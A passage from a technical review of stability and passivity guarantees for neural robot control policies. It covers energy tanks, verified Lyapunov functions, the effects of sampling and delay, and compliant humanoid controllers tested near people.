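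In a second test, someone pushed the pole away from upright several times. The LQR and the policy recovered from pushes at 12, 16, 20 and 25 seconds. A larger push at 30 seconds drained the tank, so the layer cut the force to zero, and the pole swung freely and never returned to its goal. Piccinelli and colleagues count this as a success for passivity because the motion stayed bounded, and they note that the policy could recover if it received a new energy budget. The test also reveals a hidden condition in their convergence theorem, which guarantees that the controlled machine always reaches the goal. Its proof assumes that the policy always brings the state back to the region where the LQR takes over, which is impossible when the tank is empty.

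The passivity proof covers the policy but not the policy and the LQR together. The tank records energy only while the policy controls the cart, so the LQR can add energy to the cart without any deduction from the tank.

The budgets are even more questionable. The tank for the cart started at x_t = 25, which is ½ · 25² ≈ 312 J. Lifting the 80 g pole from hanging to upright takes about 0.17 J. Friction and repeated swings add to this, but a budget more than 1,800 times larger leaves a lot of room for violent motion. The tank for a simulated UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, started at x_t = 500. This is 125,000 J, the kinetic energy of a one-tonne car at 57 km/h. The arm reached its goal without emptying the tank, but with that much energy available, the result doesn't show how the policy would behave near the limit.

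The paper warns that with an arbitrarily high initial energy level, the tank may never run out even though the robot is unstable in practice. It avoids this by measuring how much energy another controller consumes, but someone still has to check whether that amount is sensible for a machine of that size.

### Tanks around vision-language policies

*PaCo-VLA* (2026) applies the same idea to a much larger policy, a vision-language-action policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The policy outputs a virtual mass, a damping and a stiffness for each of six directions of motion, and a passivity layer corrects these values in two stages.

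The first stage deals with changes in the virtual mass. A mass m moving at speed v stores ½mv², so if the controller raises m during the motion, the stored energy grows at the rate ½ṁv². The damper removes dv² at the same time. The total is −½(2d − ṁ)v², and the layer requires

2d − (m_new − m_old)/Δt ≥ 2d_margin

If the proposal fails this test, the layer first raises the damping and then, if that isn't enough, reduces the increase in mass. Suppose the policy proposes raising the mass from 2 to 2.5 kg within 10 milliseconds at a damping of 20 N·s/m. The left-hand side is 40 − 50 = −10, so the damping would have to rise to 25 N·s/m plus the margin.

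The second stage is an energy tank. At each step, the layer adds the energy the damper has just dissipated to the tank, up to a maximum level. It then computes how much energy the remaining changes would add and applies only the fraction the tank can cover. This is gentler than a cut-off because, when the tank is empty, the robot keeps its old settings instead of going limp.

The two stages trade off against each other. The first guarantees surplus damping of at least d_margin in every direction, which could absorb some of the energy an active person adds. The second credits the tank with all the energy the damper dissipates, which the policy can later use to raise the stiffness. So until the tank is full, the surplus is not reliably available to absorb the person's energy, for the same reason as with the flying robot.

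A small tank limits the damage but has its own problems. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) used a tank that held at most 1 J as a baseline for robots that a person and a program control together. This tank broke the passivity condition by 0.036 J at the start of a session. The paper's own method, which strengthens the software spring only with energy that the person supplies, broke it by 0.002 J. The tank also made the force jump, because it can hold energy while the robot stands still and release it within a single time step.

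According to the paper, the resulting jitter has two known remedies, both with drawbacks. Filtering the force distorts it and may break the passivity condition further. A larger tank weakens the jitter but allows bigger jumps. With an estimated 5 kg at the robot's hand, even one joule is enough to move it at more than 0.6 m/s.

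## Can a neural policy be proved stable without an energy argument?

A neural policy can be proved stable without an energy argument, but so far only for small machines, and the proof needs either a model of whatever the machine touches or a limit on the forces it will encounter. Researchers usually train a second neural network alongside the policy to act as a Lyapunov function, then run a program that checks the function at every state in some region. The function doesn't have to be an energy, so the policy doesn't have to behave like springs and dampers. Such a policy can balance a pole on a cart or fly a drone, whereas Khader's energy-shaping policies need a motor for every direction of motion.

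### The conditions and the region of attraction

Let x list the robot's positions and velocities, measured from the goal. Under the policy π they change at the rate f(x, π(x)). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions that a candidate function V has to meet:

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x)

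∇V is the gradient of V, and the positive number κ sets how fast V must fall. Both sides of the last inequality approach zero near the goal, so checkers usually leave out a small neighbourhood around it.

Motors have limited torque, so few policies meet these conditions everywhere. The checker works inside a box of states and tests whether V falls wherever V(x) is below some level ρ. It also has to confirm that the motion can't leave the box, since V can keep falling even as the robot leaves. If both tests succeed, every motion that starts in the box with V(x) < ρ ends at the goal or in the small neighbourhood around it.

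The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the robot reaches the goal. A stability proof usually covers only part of this set.

### Balancing a pendulum

One test case in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) is a 1 kg pendulum on a one-metre rod, which a motor has to balance upright with at most 15 N·m of torque. The motion obeys ω̇ = 9.81 sin θ + u, where θ is the angle from upright, ω is the angular velocity and u is the motor torque.

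This pendulum is simple enough to prove by hand. Take the policy u = −20θ − 4ω and the candidate V = 8θ² + θω + ½ω². Differentiating V gives

dV/dt = −20θ² + 9.81θ sin θ − 8θω + 9.81ω sin θ − 3ω²

This is negative for every θ and ω except at rest. But the formula holds only while the policy commands no more than 15 N·m, which is certain as long as V is below 3.4. The proof therefore covers a pendulum that starts at rest up to 37° from upright. The proved set fills 15% of the area spanned by angles within ±180° and angular velocities within ±3 rad/s.

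A better policy could recover from much further away, because holding the rod horizontal takes only 9.81 N·m. Wei and colleagues trained networks for both the policy and V, and their proof covers 72 to 75% of the same box. A standard linear controller reached 23%. The proof also allows for friction and a small oscillating torque, so it guarantees that the pendulum ends up near upright, but not that it comes to rest there.

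### Training, checking and retraining

Training penalises V at sampled states where it breaks a condition. Once V meets the conditions at every sampled state, the checker searches the whole box for a counterexample. If it finds one, the training program adds that state to the samples and trains again. The loop ends when the checker proves that the box contains no counterexamples, or when time runs out.

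*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows one step of this loop on a system with two variables. The candidate V had eight neurons, which divided the box into sixteen flat pieces, and ten of them contained violations. The system was stable, so the failed check means only that this V doesn't prove stability.

Most checkers use either constraint solving or bound propagation. A constraint solver such as dReal treats the conditions as a logic problem and searches for a state that violates them. Bound propagation, which α,β-CROWN uses, replaces each nonlinear step of the calculation with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below. Combining these lines through all the layers bounds the final result for a whole box of states at once.

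Both cut a box into smaller ones when the answer is unclear. For the pendulum, one such box covers angles from 0.2 to 0.3 rad and speeds from 0.4 to 0.6 rad/s. A crude bound adds up the largest value each term of dV/dt can take in this box. The total is +0.69, which doesn't show whether V falls throughout the box, although dV/dt is −1.18 at the centre. Cutting the box into quarters gives bounds of −0.10, −0.21, −0.29 and −0.39. These are all negative, so V falls throughout the box.

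A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, while dReal runs on ordinary processors. On the smallest of Wei's pendulum networks, dReal ran for more than an hour in two of four attempts to check that V decreases. α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds, and Wei's own checker, which also uses limits on how sharply the network can curve, took 0.7 seconds.

Training can also make verification easier. Bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so training can improve the bound directly instead of the values at sampled states. Li and colleagues report that, for a model of a drone flying in a vertical plane, training this way made verification five times faster than training only on counterexamples.

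### The largest systems so far

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of states. These are Wei and colleagues' average times for checking that V decreases, the slowest part of the proof, on one high-end consumer graphics card.

| System | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| SCARA arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

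The SCARA arm, a common four-joint factory design, appears to be the largest robot arm for which anyone has completed such a proof. The check succeeded for all four training runs, but the policy had only 32 hidden neurons, the three rotating joints could move only about 30° either way, and the arm was only simulated. By contrast, Khader's energy-shaping policy ran on a real seven-joint arm in 2021, because its proof needs no search over states.

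A seven-joint arm has 14 states. Going from six to eight states multiplied the checking time by 68. If each further pair of states did the same, checking the arm would take more than 300 years on that card. This is a rough guide, since the machines differ in more than size, and better checkers will reduce the time. For example, *Hyperlyve* divides a network into its flat pieces over 150 times faster than competing tools. However, Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such piecewise-flat Lyapunov functions is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every instance unless P = NP.

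Other recent results point to the same limit. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trained a working controller for a drone with 12 states, but verification was difficult in higher dimensions. Even for three six-state machines, most of the evidence came from tests. In the *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2026), the Lyapunov problem still involved a drone moving in a vertical plane, with a small neural network replacing its equations of motion.

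Some researchers design V to satisfy some of the proof's conditions automatically, which leaves fewer to check. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive away from the goal. The paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

### Proofs, samples and probabilities

Papers use "stability guarantee" for results of very different strength. Four earlier methods show the range.

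Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) learned a statistical model of the robot with uncertainty estimates and checked the Lyapunov condition against it. Their guarantee holds with high probability if the model's assumptions are right. Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the policy and the Lyapunov function V together and had a constraint solver check them, which gives a formal proof for the equations they wrote down.

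Han and colleagues (2020) made V part of an actor-critic method, a kind of reinforcement learning in which one network acts and another evaluates. Their method needs no equations of motion, but it enforces the decrease of V only on average over data the policy has collected, so it gives no formal proof. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), Lujie Yang and colleagues returned to formal proof, using gradients to search quickly for counterexamples and α,β-CROWN for the final check.

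*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller to levitate an iron ball in simulation, then uses dReal to confirm the stability conditions throughout a region. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025) fits certificates to noisy recordings from real robots. This avoids an idealised model, but a further argument is needed to extend the certificate to states the robot never visited. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) covers systems with random disturbances, where even a formal proof can guarantee success only with a certain probability.

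Reinforcement learning already produces a natural candidate for V, the *value function*, which estimates the total future cost from each state. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) explains why this candidate often fails. Its example is x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k with a cost of x² + u² per step, where each step's cost counts γ times as much as the previous one's. At γ = 0.3, even the optimal policy is unstable. It lets the error grow by 8% per step because later costs count for so little that stopping the growth would raise the total cost.

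In this example, the optimal policy is stable for every γ above 1/3, but adding a correction to the value function proves stability only for γ above 0.81. Long and colleagues let V rise temporarily, as long as a weighted average of its values over the next few steps falls. Averaging over two steps lowers the limit to 0.62, and using more steps brings it closer to 1/3. They found functions that meet this condition for policies trained on standard simulated tasks. When they trained the policy and V together, the averaged condition also gave larger formally verified regions.

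### Controllers that are stable for every setting

Another approach, the *Youla parameterisation*, avoids the check altogether. It dates from the 1970s and describes every linear controller that stabilises a given linear machine. The controller runs a model of the machine and subtracts its prediction from the sensor measurements. If the model is exact, the difference contains only outside disturbances, and the controller's own commands can't affect it. The controller can then pass this difference through any stable system, because there is no loop in which energy or error could build up. If the machine is unstable on its own, it needs a base controller to stabilise it first.

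Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in 2021, can serve as that stable system. They are neural networks with memory, built so that any choice of weights gives a stable network with finite gain. *Neural System Level Synthesis* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) extends the approach to nonlinear machines. As with energy shaping, ordinary training can then adjust the weights without constraints.

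Contact can undo this guarantee by closing the loop again. Suppose a robot moves according to x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + u_k + w_k, where w_k is a disturbance, and its policy commands three times the last disturbance that the model inferred. In free space the robot is stable. Now let it press on a springy object that adds −0.5x_k to the motion. Because the model doesn't include the spring, the controller treats this force as a disturbance and responds with u_k = −1.5x_{k−1}. The result is

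x_{k+1} = −1.5x_{k−1}

so the motion grows by half every two steps. A multiplier below two would have been safe here. In general, these methods tolerate model errors only if the policy's gain is small enough for the size of the error.

### What each proof must know

The proofs differ most in what they require about the surroundings.

| Kind of proof | Knowledge of the robot | Assumption about the surroundings |
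|---|---|---|
| Energy-shaping policy | Gravity, and a motor for every direction of motion | They are passive |
| Energy tank | Motor torques and joint movements | They are passive |
| Learned Lyapunov function | Equations of motion, or a model with a known error limit | The model includes them, or their forces stay within a known limit |
| Stabilising parameterisation | A model and, if needed, a base controller | The model includes them, or their forces depend only weakly on the robot's motion |

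Wei and colleagues state that their method can't prove stability for an unknown model. It can tolerate a difference between the model and the real machine, but someone has to establish a limit on that difference separately. A passivity proof needs no model of the surroundings, provided that they generate no more energy than the robot's margin can absorb.

### Can contact count as a disturbance?

Khader and colleagues argue that a neural policy can't be proved stable without an energy argument, because contact forces are too large and last too long. A comparison of forces supports their argument. The proof for the SCARA arm holds only for vertical forces up to 0.025 N at the hand, about the weight of a small coin. The gentlest push in Dyck's experiment on human arms was 2 N, eighty times as much.

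*Hyperlyve* and Wei's method also assume smooth equations of motion, but an impact reverses a velocity almost instantly. The reversal can raise V even when energy falls. Suppose the pendulum is at 0.3 rad, swinging toward upright at 1 rad/s, when it hits something and rebounds at 0.8 rad/s. It loses 36% of its kinetic energy, yet V jumps from 0.92 to 1.28. A storage function made up of kinetic and potential energy wouldn't rise in such a collision.

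One good reply is *input-to-state stability*. It requires the robot's deviation from the goal to stay below the sum of two terms, one that fades with time and one that depends on the largest disturbance so far. A stronger push may then cause a larger deviation, but not an unbounded one. For the hand-made pendulum policy, with a disturbing torque of at most d,

√V(t) ≤ e^(−0.58t) √V(0) + 1.22d

The bound is valid for d up to 1.5 N·m, equivalent to a push of 1.5 N at the end of the rod, because a larger torque could raise V above 3.4. This estimate is conservative, since the pendulum would withstand a steady push of 2 N. Unlike a passivity argument alone, the bound also covers pushes from any source, including a person who is adding energy.

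The reply works less well when the force depends on the robot's own motion. Suppose a spring pushes the pendulum back toward upright with a force that grows with the deviation. The inequality above proves stability only if the spring's stiffness is below about 2.2 N/m at the end of the rod, but the relaxed arm in Dyck's experiment had a stiffness of 71 N/m. The same policy is passive while the motor stays within its limit, and the passivity theorem then covers a passive spring of any stiffness. The theorem uses the direction of the force as well as its size, whereas the input-to-state argument uses only the size and so must also cover a force that pushes the pendulum over.

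The other reply is to include contact in the model. Li and colleagues and Wei's group both describe ways to treat uncertain quantities as extra inputs to the check, so a proof could cover a range of object masses or arm stiffnesses. In *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2021) go further and model contact switching on and off. In their equations, the gap and the contact force are never negative, and at least one of them is always zero. They then look for a Lyapunov function that covers the policy and the contacts together.

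This answers the objection in principle, but every uncertain quantity adds a dimension to the search. An object that can move in one direction adds two states, the same increase that lengthened Wei's check from minutes to hours. The modeller also has to know where contact can occur and how each object responds. Nobody has such a model for a person who may grab any part of the arm and tense up halfway through.

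## Do the proofs hold on real robots running current policies?

Sampling, delay and flexible joints weaken the energy proofs on real robots, and most current policies also move the set-point, which breaks one of the proofs' assumptions. Most of the proofs are for a robot that senses its position and adjusts its motors continuously, but a real controller does both in steps.

### Energy from a held command

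Suppose a controller reads the position of a robot's hand every T seconds, computes the force of a software spring with stiffness K, and holds that force until the next reading. If the hand moves at speed v, the force is wrong by Kvt at t seconds after a reading. The spring resists too weakly when someone pushes the hand away from the set-point, and pushes too hard when the hand returns. In both cases the error is in the direction of motion and averages KvT/2, so it adds energy at an average rate of ½KTv², as a damper with coefficient −KT/2 would.

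Physical damping, such as friction in the joints, has to absorb this energy. For a robot that moves along one line, with physical damping b, a software spring K and a software damper B, Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems*, derived the condition

b > KT/2 + |B|

A robot that meets the passivity bound is passive. If a robot doesn't meet it, some passive object can make the pair unstable. *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound* (Roberts, Moore and Colgate, 2024) found and closed a gap in the original proof. It also showed that if the command arrives n steps late, damping above (2n+1)KT/2 + |B| is enough for passivity, because the force is then out of date by n + ½ steps on average.

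The table applies these conditions to a 1,000 N/m spring without a software damper. The last column describes a 2 kg mass on that spring with no friction and no delay.

| Updates per second | Damping needed (N·s/m) | Damping needed with a one-step delay (N·s/m) | Size of each swing relative to the one a cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 60 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
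| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

A policy that computed the spring force 50 times a second would need 10 N·s/m of friction, while an inner controller that updates 1,000 times a second needs only 0.5 N·s/m. This is a good reason to have the inner controller compute the spring force.

Because of the term |B|, software damping raises the physical damping the robot needs. The controller estimates velocity from the last two position readings, so the estimate describes the previous step. If a vibration reverses direction at every step, the software damper therefore pushes in the direction of motion instead of against it. Roberts and colleagues derived the condition b > KT/2 − B cos ωT, which must hold at every angular frequency ω up to half the sampling rate. A software damper thus helps at low frequencies but does harm above a quarter of the sampling rate, which is 250 Hz for a controller with 1,000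 updates a second but only 12.5 Hz for one with 50.

This affects the passivity margin for active people. If a person can generate energy like a damper with coefficient −η, Roberts and colleagues add η to the right-hand side of the condition. Strictly, physical friction would have to supply the cautious 31 N·s/m calculated earlier. That requirement is probably too strict, because Dyck's group looked for energy generation only up to 10 Hz, where a software damper updated 1,000 times a second still has 99.8% of its nominal effect. With 50 updates a second, it has only 31%.

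If velocity is instead estimated with Tustin's approximation, a standard method of converting continuous formulas into time steps, the condition becomes b > KT/2 − B. This seems to allow a robot with no friction, but a delay of a fraction of a time step then destroys passivity, however much friction the robot has. Limited sensor resolution also makes the damping force jump. A sensor that registers increments of 0.008 mm and is read every millisecond gives speeds in jumps of 8 mm/s, so the force of a 31 N·s/m software damper would change by 0.25 N at a time.

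A robot whose software spring is much stiffer than the condition permits may still be stable in contact with a human arm, because human arms have limited stiffness.

### Delays, elastic joints and imperfect motors

In *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021), an operator steered the arm of a legged robot with a force-feedback device over a delayed link. Without a passivity layer, the delay made the device and the robot oscillate out of phase, and the energy tank's level went negative. The researchers froze the system as soon as the oscillations began to grow, to protect the hardware. With the layer, both machines moved smoothly.

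Some robots measure the contact force and compute how a virtual mass would move in response. *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026) calls the usual passivity result for such robots optimistic. With sampling, the result holds against a stiff object only if the virtual mass exceeds a minimum that depends on the object's stiffness and on T. This limits how light a designer can make a heavy arm feel. *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems* (2025) checks passivity by adding up the energy the robot absorbs and injects during contact. With a virtual mass of 10 kg and a contact stiffness of 5,000 N/m, the net energy stayed positive with only a slight violation.

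Elastic joints limit the stiffness a robot can produce passively, whatever the sampling rate. In a series elastic actuator, the motor drives the joint through a physical spring. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) shows that, with a common arrangement of nested control loops, such a joint can passively imitate only a spring softer than the physical one. The passivity guarantee doesn't hold if a policy commands a higher stiffness.

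A single joint with a software spring and damper and a fixed set-point stays passive when the motor's torque limit caps their combined torque, because the capped spring still stores a definite amount of energy at each position. But while the torque is at its limit, the damper may contribute nothing, which leaves only friction as the passivity margin. The limit can break passivity when the spring is defined at the hand, because that spring couples the joints. If one joint reaches its limit and another doesn't, the resulting force is no longer the slope of any energy function, and the hand can gain energy by moving around a closed path.

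Inaccurate torque also makes an energy tank's count wrong, because the count is based on the commanded torque. If the motors deliver 10% more torque than commanded, a 2 J tank releases 2.2 J. A constant error is worse because it continues after the cut-off. An extra 0.5 N·m on a joint that turns 2 rad adds another 1 J that the tank does not record.

### Measuring the energy while the robot runs

The running energy total that tells the classic passivity controller when to add damping is called a *passivity observer*. Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002), in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, compute

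E = T Σ f v

where f and v are the force and velocity at each step, counted so that energy entering the controlled system is positive. If E falls below zero, the controller adds a damping force αv with α = −E/(Tv²). In one step, this removes exactly the energy generated.

The method was tested on Excalibur, a device that lets a person feel simulated objects through a handle. The simulated object was a toy block with a stiffness of 90,000 N/m, and the controller updated 1,000 times a second. At these values, Colgate and Schenkel's condition would require more than 45 N·s/m of friction. Without added damping, the handle kept bouncing off the block. The system absorbed energy during the first two bounces but began to generate it after the third.

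With the damping switched on, the handle settled after about 13 bounces. The damping started only after the eighth bounce, because the first bounces had built up an energy surplus that the system could use before E became negative. A robot near people could build up a much larger surplus. Someone who pushes it with 10 N at 0.2 m/s for ten seconds puts in 20 J, and the robot could return all of it in one violent movement before the damping started.

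Hannaford and colleagues reduced the problem by resetting E to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 N for 10 milliseconds, which they took as a sign of free motion. With the resets, the handle settled after about eight bounces, and the damping began 0.2 seconds earlier. But the thresholds needed tuning, because some settings made free motion feel sluggish and others never triggered a reset during contact.

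The formula for α also calls for large forces at low speed. To remove one millijoule in one millisecond, the controller needs 10 N at 10 cm/s but 100 N at 1 cm/s. In a separate experiment where one robot followed another along a steel wall, the researchers saw noisy corrections during slow motion.

In *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems*, Ware, Ye and colleagues (2009) monitor power instead of accumulated energy, so no energy credit builds up. They tested this on a motorised steering wheel at 100 updates a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds in each direction and a formula simulating the person's hand. Contact with a simulated 1,000 N/m wall threw the wheel back sharply without the controller, but caused only a small reaction with it before the contact became steady. The method needs a model of the energy stored on the far side of the link, and the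 program has to switch it off at zero velocity to avoid dividing by zero.

These observers use sampled velocities, a source of error that the stepwise energy tank avoids by counting energy as torque times joint movement. *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* describes a connection between a physical machine and a stepwise program that stays passive at any sampling time. Such methods address the sampling error, but not the energy that the policy's own commands add.

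### A moving set-point adds energy

Most current policies leave the force calculation to an inner controller. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMimic*, describe the prevalent design for whole-body control, in which a network sends a target position to a software spring and damper in each joint. The inner controller can run much faster than the network, which makes the sampling condition easier to meet. But the set-point x_d now moves, and the energy balance gains a term:

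dS/dt = ẋF − bẋ² + K(x_d − x)ẋ_d

The last term is the power the policy supplies. It is positive whenever the set-point moves away from the hand, even if the stiffness never changes.

Suppose a person's body blocks a robot arm whose software spring has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. Because the robot's hand has not reached its target, the policy moves the set-point another 3 cm ahead with each command. The first shift stores 0.45 J in the spring, and the second brings the total to 1.8 J, because the energy grows with the square of the stretch.

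| Shifts of 3 cm | Force on the person (N) | Energy in the spring (J) | Highest speed after release (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 90 | 4.05 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 120 | 7.20 | 1.55 |

At 25 commands a second, the four shifts together take less than a fifth of a second. An energy tank that tracks motor work stays full during this time and starts to empty only when the person moves away and the arm lunges forward.

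The speeds assume no damping and an *effective mass* of 6 kg, the mass the arm presents at the point and in the direction of contact. In *When Robots Outweigh Objects*, Park, Bronars and Agrawal (2026) found average effective masses of 6 to 16 kg for arms in public simulated datasets, where the objects weighed 8 to 250 g.

The policy can limit the build-up by specifying each increment from the hand's actual position instead of the previous set-point. The spring then never stretches by more than 3 cm. The robot still isn't passive, because it can keep pulling with 30 N as the hand moves, which supplies up to 30 J of energy per metre.

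The time between commands matters as well. Park and colleagues analyse a robot and an object that move together while the policy holds a target that is wrong by a distance e. After a short hold of Δ seconds, the resulting position error is about

½ · m_r/(m_r + m_o) · ω_n² e Δ²

where m_r and m_o are the masses of the robot and the object, and ω_n is the natural frequency of the inner controller. With a heavy robot, a target error of 1 cm and ω_n = 10 rad/s, the error is 0.2 mm after 20 milliseconds and 0.8 mm after 40. It grows with the square of the hold time. In their simulations, a heavy robot pushing a light object needed 16 times as many demonstrations as a light robot pushing a heavy one to reach the same success rate. Reinforcement learning succeeded at every combination of masses, so training can compensate for the mismatch.

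Policies can also change a robot's stiffness without changing the inner controller's settings. Margolis and colleagues point out that soft joint controllers don't necessarily make a soft robot, since the network can move the set-points to resist a push. The network computes this extra stiffness at a slower rate than the inner controller runs. If it adds 600 N/m at 50 updates a second, the sampling condition requires another 6 N·s/m of physical damping.

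### Where a passivity layer could sit

Vision-language-action policies differ in what they command. *PaCo-VLA*'s policy proposes the mass, damping and stiffness of an impedance controller. In *Compliant GMT* (Parsuram, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model instead produces a reference motion for a humanoid. A second network encodes this motion as 64 numbers, and a third, the adapter, corrects them when something pushes the robot. A fourth, the motion tracker, turns the result into joint targets 50 times a second, and the joint controllers then compute the torques.

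A passivity layer needs a force and a velocity, or a stretch and a stiffness. It can't measure power in the reference motion or in the 64 numbers, because no force appears at those stages. It could work between the tracker and the joint controllers, where it could calculate how much energy each new set-point would add to the software springs. If a 1,000 N/m spring is already stretched by 3 cm and the tank holds 0.5 J, the layer would cut a requested stretch of 6 cm to 4.4 cm.

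The other place for the layer is between the joint controllers and the motors, where it can count the work that the torques do. This count would also include energy from errors in the joint controllers. But, as the blocked arm shows, a layer there detects the energy only when the arm starts moving. Checking the set-points first and the torques afterwards would cover both cases, provided the torque layer counts each joule only once.

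Neither place requires access to the large model's weights. The hard part is deciding what the robot should do when the budget runs out, especially if it stands on two legs.

### Robots that must not lose power

A purely passive robot can't keep walking, and refilling its energy tank for every step would suspend the guarantee each time. Cutting the power is not a safe fallback either. If a 35 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 J, compared with the energy limits of 4 to 10 J in the maze experiment.

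A walking robot often has to take a step to keep its balance, so leaving only gravity compensation outside the energy tank, as with the flying robot, isn't enough. The arms could have their own tank while the legs ran without an energy limit. This would cap the energy the arm motors add, but the legs could still drive the whole body into someone, and a 35 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 17.5 J of kinetic energy.

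Standing is easier. Margolis and colleagues cite passivity-based controllers that balance a humanoid while its hands and feet yield to contact, such as those on TORO, a robot from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Engineers designed these controllers from equations of motion. Recent learned controllers for humanoids are trained to yield through rewards, without a passivity proof.

### Compliance learned from rewards

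Margolis and colleagues first computed how a humanoid's whole body should yield when a force F pulls on its hand. The hand should move by F/K from the reference motion, where K is the stiffness, while the feet stay in place and the body keeps its balance. The policy is rewarded for matching this yielding motion, but its only inputs are the reference motion and the robot's joint and body sensor readings, so it has to infer the force. Its estimate is off by 4 N on average. With an allowed position error of 10 cm, the lowest stiffness they considered feasible was therefore 4/0.1 = 40 N/m.

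In simulation, the robot raised its arm into a wall, clipped a table while walking and hit a misplaced box. At its soft setting, it produced roughly half the collision force of a policy trained to follow the motion stiffly. The stiff policy was trained with the same pushes, so exposure to pushes alone did not make it gentle. Tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid confirmed the behaviour only qualitatively.

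*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured forces on the real robot. Training rewards the robot for moving its shoulders, elbows and hands like small masses on springs and dampers, with the driving force capped at a chosen limit between 5 and 15 N. With a fixed target and no sampling, this spring-damper model would be passive for the same reason as the joint with capped torque. But the robot only learns to imitate the model, so the proof does not apply to the robot itself.

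The researchers pushed the robot's wrist with a handheld force gauge while its base stood still.

| Policy | Forces during training | Measured force (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to withstand strong pushes | Up to 30 N on the hands | 51.14 at the peak |
| Ordinary motion tracking | None | 24.59 at the peak |
| GentleHumanoid, limit set to 10 N | Simulated contact on shoulders, elbows and hands | About 5 to 15 |

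The policy trained to withstand pushes resisted twice as hard as the one trained without them. This is a reason for caution about a common way of making robots robust, which is to disturb them during training but still reward them for staying on course. A robot trained this way would push against a person trapped by its arm as it would against any other disturbance.

The 10 N setting is also a target rather than a guaranteed maximum. Lu and colleagues report that the real robot occasionally overshot it by 1 to 3 N. Training penalized forces only once they exceeded the limit by 10 N. They attribute the overshoots to differences between the simulator and the hardware, and suggest adding touch sensors.

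Next, the robot hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure pads, first in the right position and then deliberately out of place. GentleHumanoid kept the forces bounded both times, while the other two policies produced rising or unstable forces or failed to complete the hug. The researchers describe GentleHumanoid's hugs with people of different heights and builds as stable and comfortable, but they measured the hugging forces on the mannequin, not on people.

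Compliance can cause oscillation. Early versions of the adapter in Parsuram and colleagues' system made the arms shake as they yielded, and stronger penalties on jerky commands didn't stop the shaking. The researchers then penalised corrections that reinforced the motion, meaning set-point changes with the same sign as changes in joint velocity. This is close to what a passivity layer does, but a training penalty only makes such corrections less likely.

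### Unfamiliar loads and people nearby

Parsuram and colleagues built their system on SONIC, a motion tracker trained without sustained loads on its arms. In tests on 128 motions outside its training data, SONIC completed 95.3% without a load. When forces of up to 60 N pulled on both hands, it completed 82.0%, and its average position error grew from 13.5 to 70.8 cm. Anyone standing half a metre from the planned path could have been in the robot's way. Further training with loads raised success under the same pull to 86.7% and cut the error to 34.9 cm.

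They also tested what such pulls do to a vision-language-action policy. The task, apparently simulated, was to walk to a table and lift a box. They fine-tuned one GR00T policy to work with SONIC and another to work with the compliant system, both without disturbances. They then ran each policy 50 times per condition.

| Disturbance | Successes with SONIC | Successes with the compliant system |
|---|---|---|
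| None | 48 | 49 |
| 20 N pull close to the table | 34 | 44 |
| 40 N pull close to the table | 30 | 41 |
| 60 N pull early in the walk | 28 | 46 |

In many trials, the low-level controller determined whether the robot succeeded, even though both large policies had been trained the same way. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because a pull early in the walk leaves more time to recover. A successful trial shows only that the robot lifted the box. In one failure with SONIC, the robot stumbled forward and hit the box, which might have been more serious if a person had been standing there.

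A humanoid robot with gentle arms can still fall. When Parsuram and colleagues tested GentleHumanoid without any outside force, it stayed upright in 68.6% of walking segments and 46.2% of dynamic ones. Their own system, at a soft setting, stayed upright in 97.1% and 88.0%. Lu and colleagues had removed some highly dynamic motions from GentleHumanoid's training data, so the dynamic test was partly outside its intended use. When a growing force pulled a standing robot's hand down, SoftMimic and Parsuram and colleagues' system squatted, but GentleHumanoid kept its knees straight and eventually fell.

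The forces in these experiments acted mainly on the arms. Parsuram and colleagues trained their adapter with forces on the hands only and left contact with other parts of the body to future work. They let people pull the real robot while it danced and observed that it yielded safely, but they measured its collision forces in simulation. None of the three humanoid papers reports the force on a person's body during an unexpected collision, so their evidence on behaviour near people is mostly qualitative.

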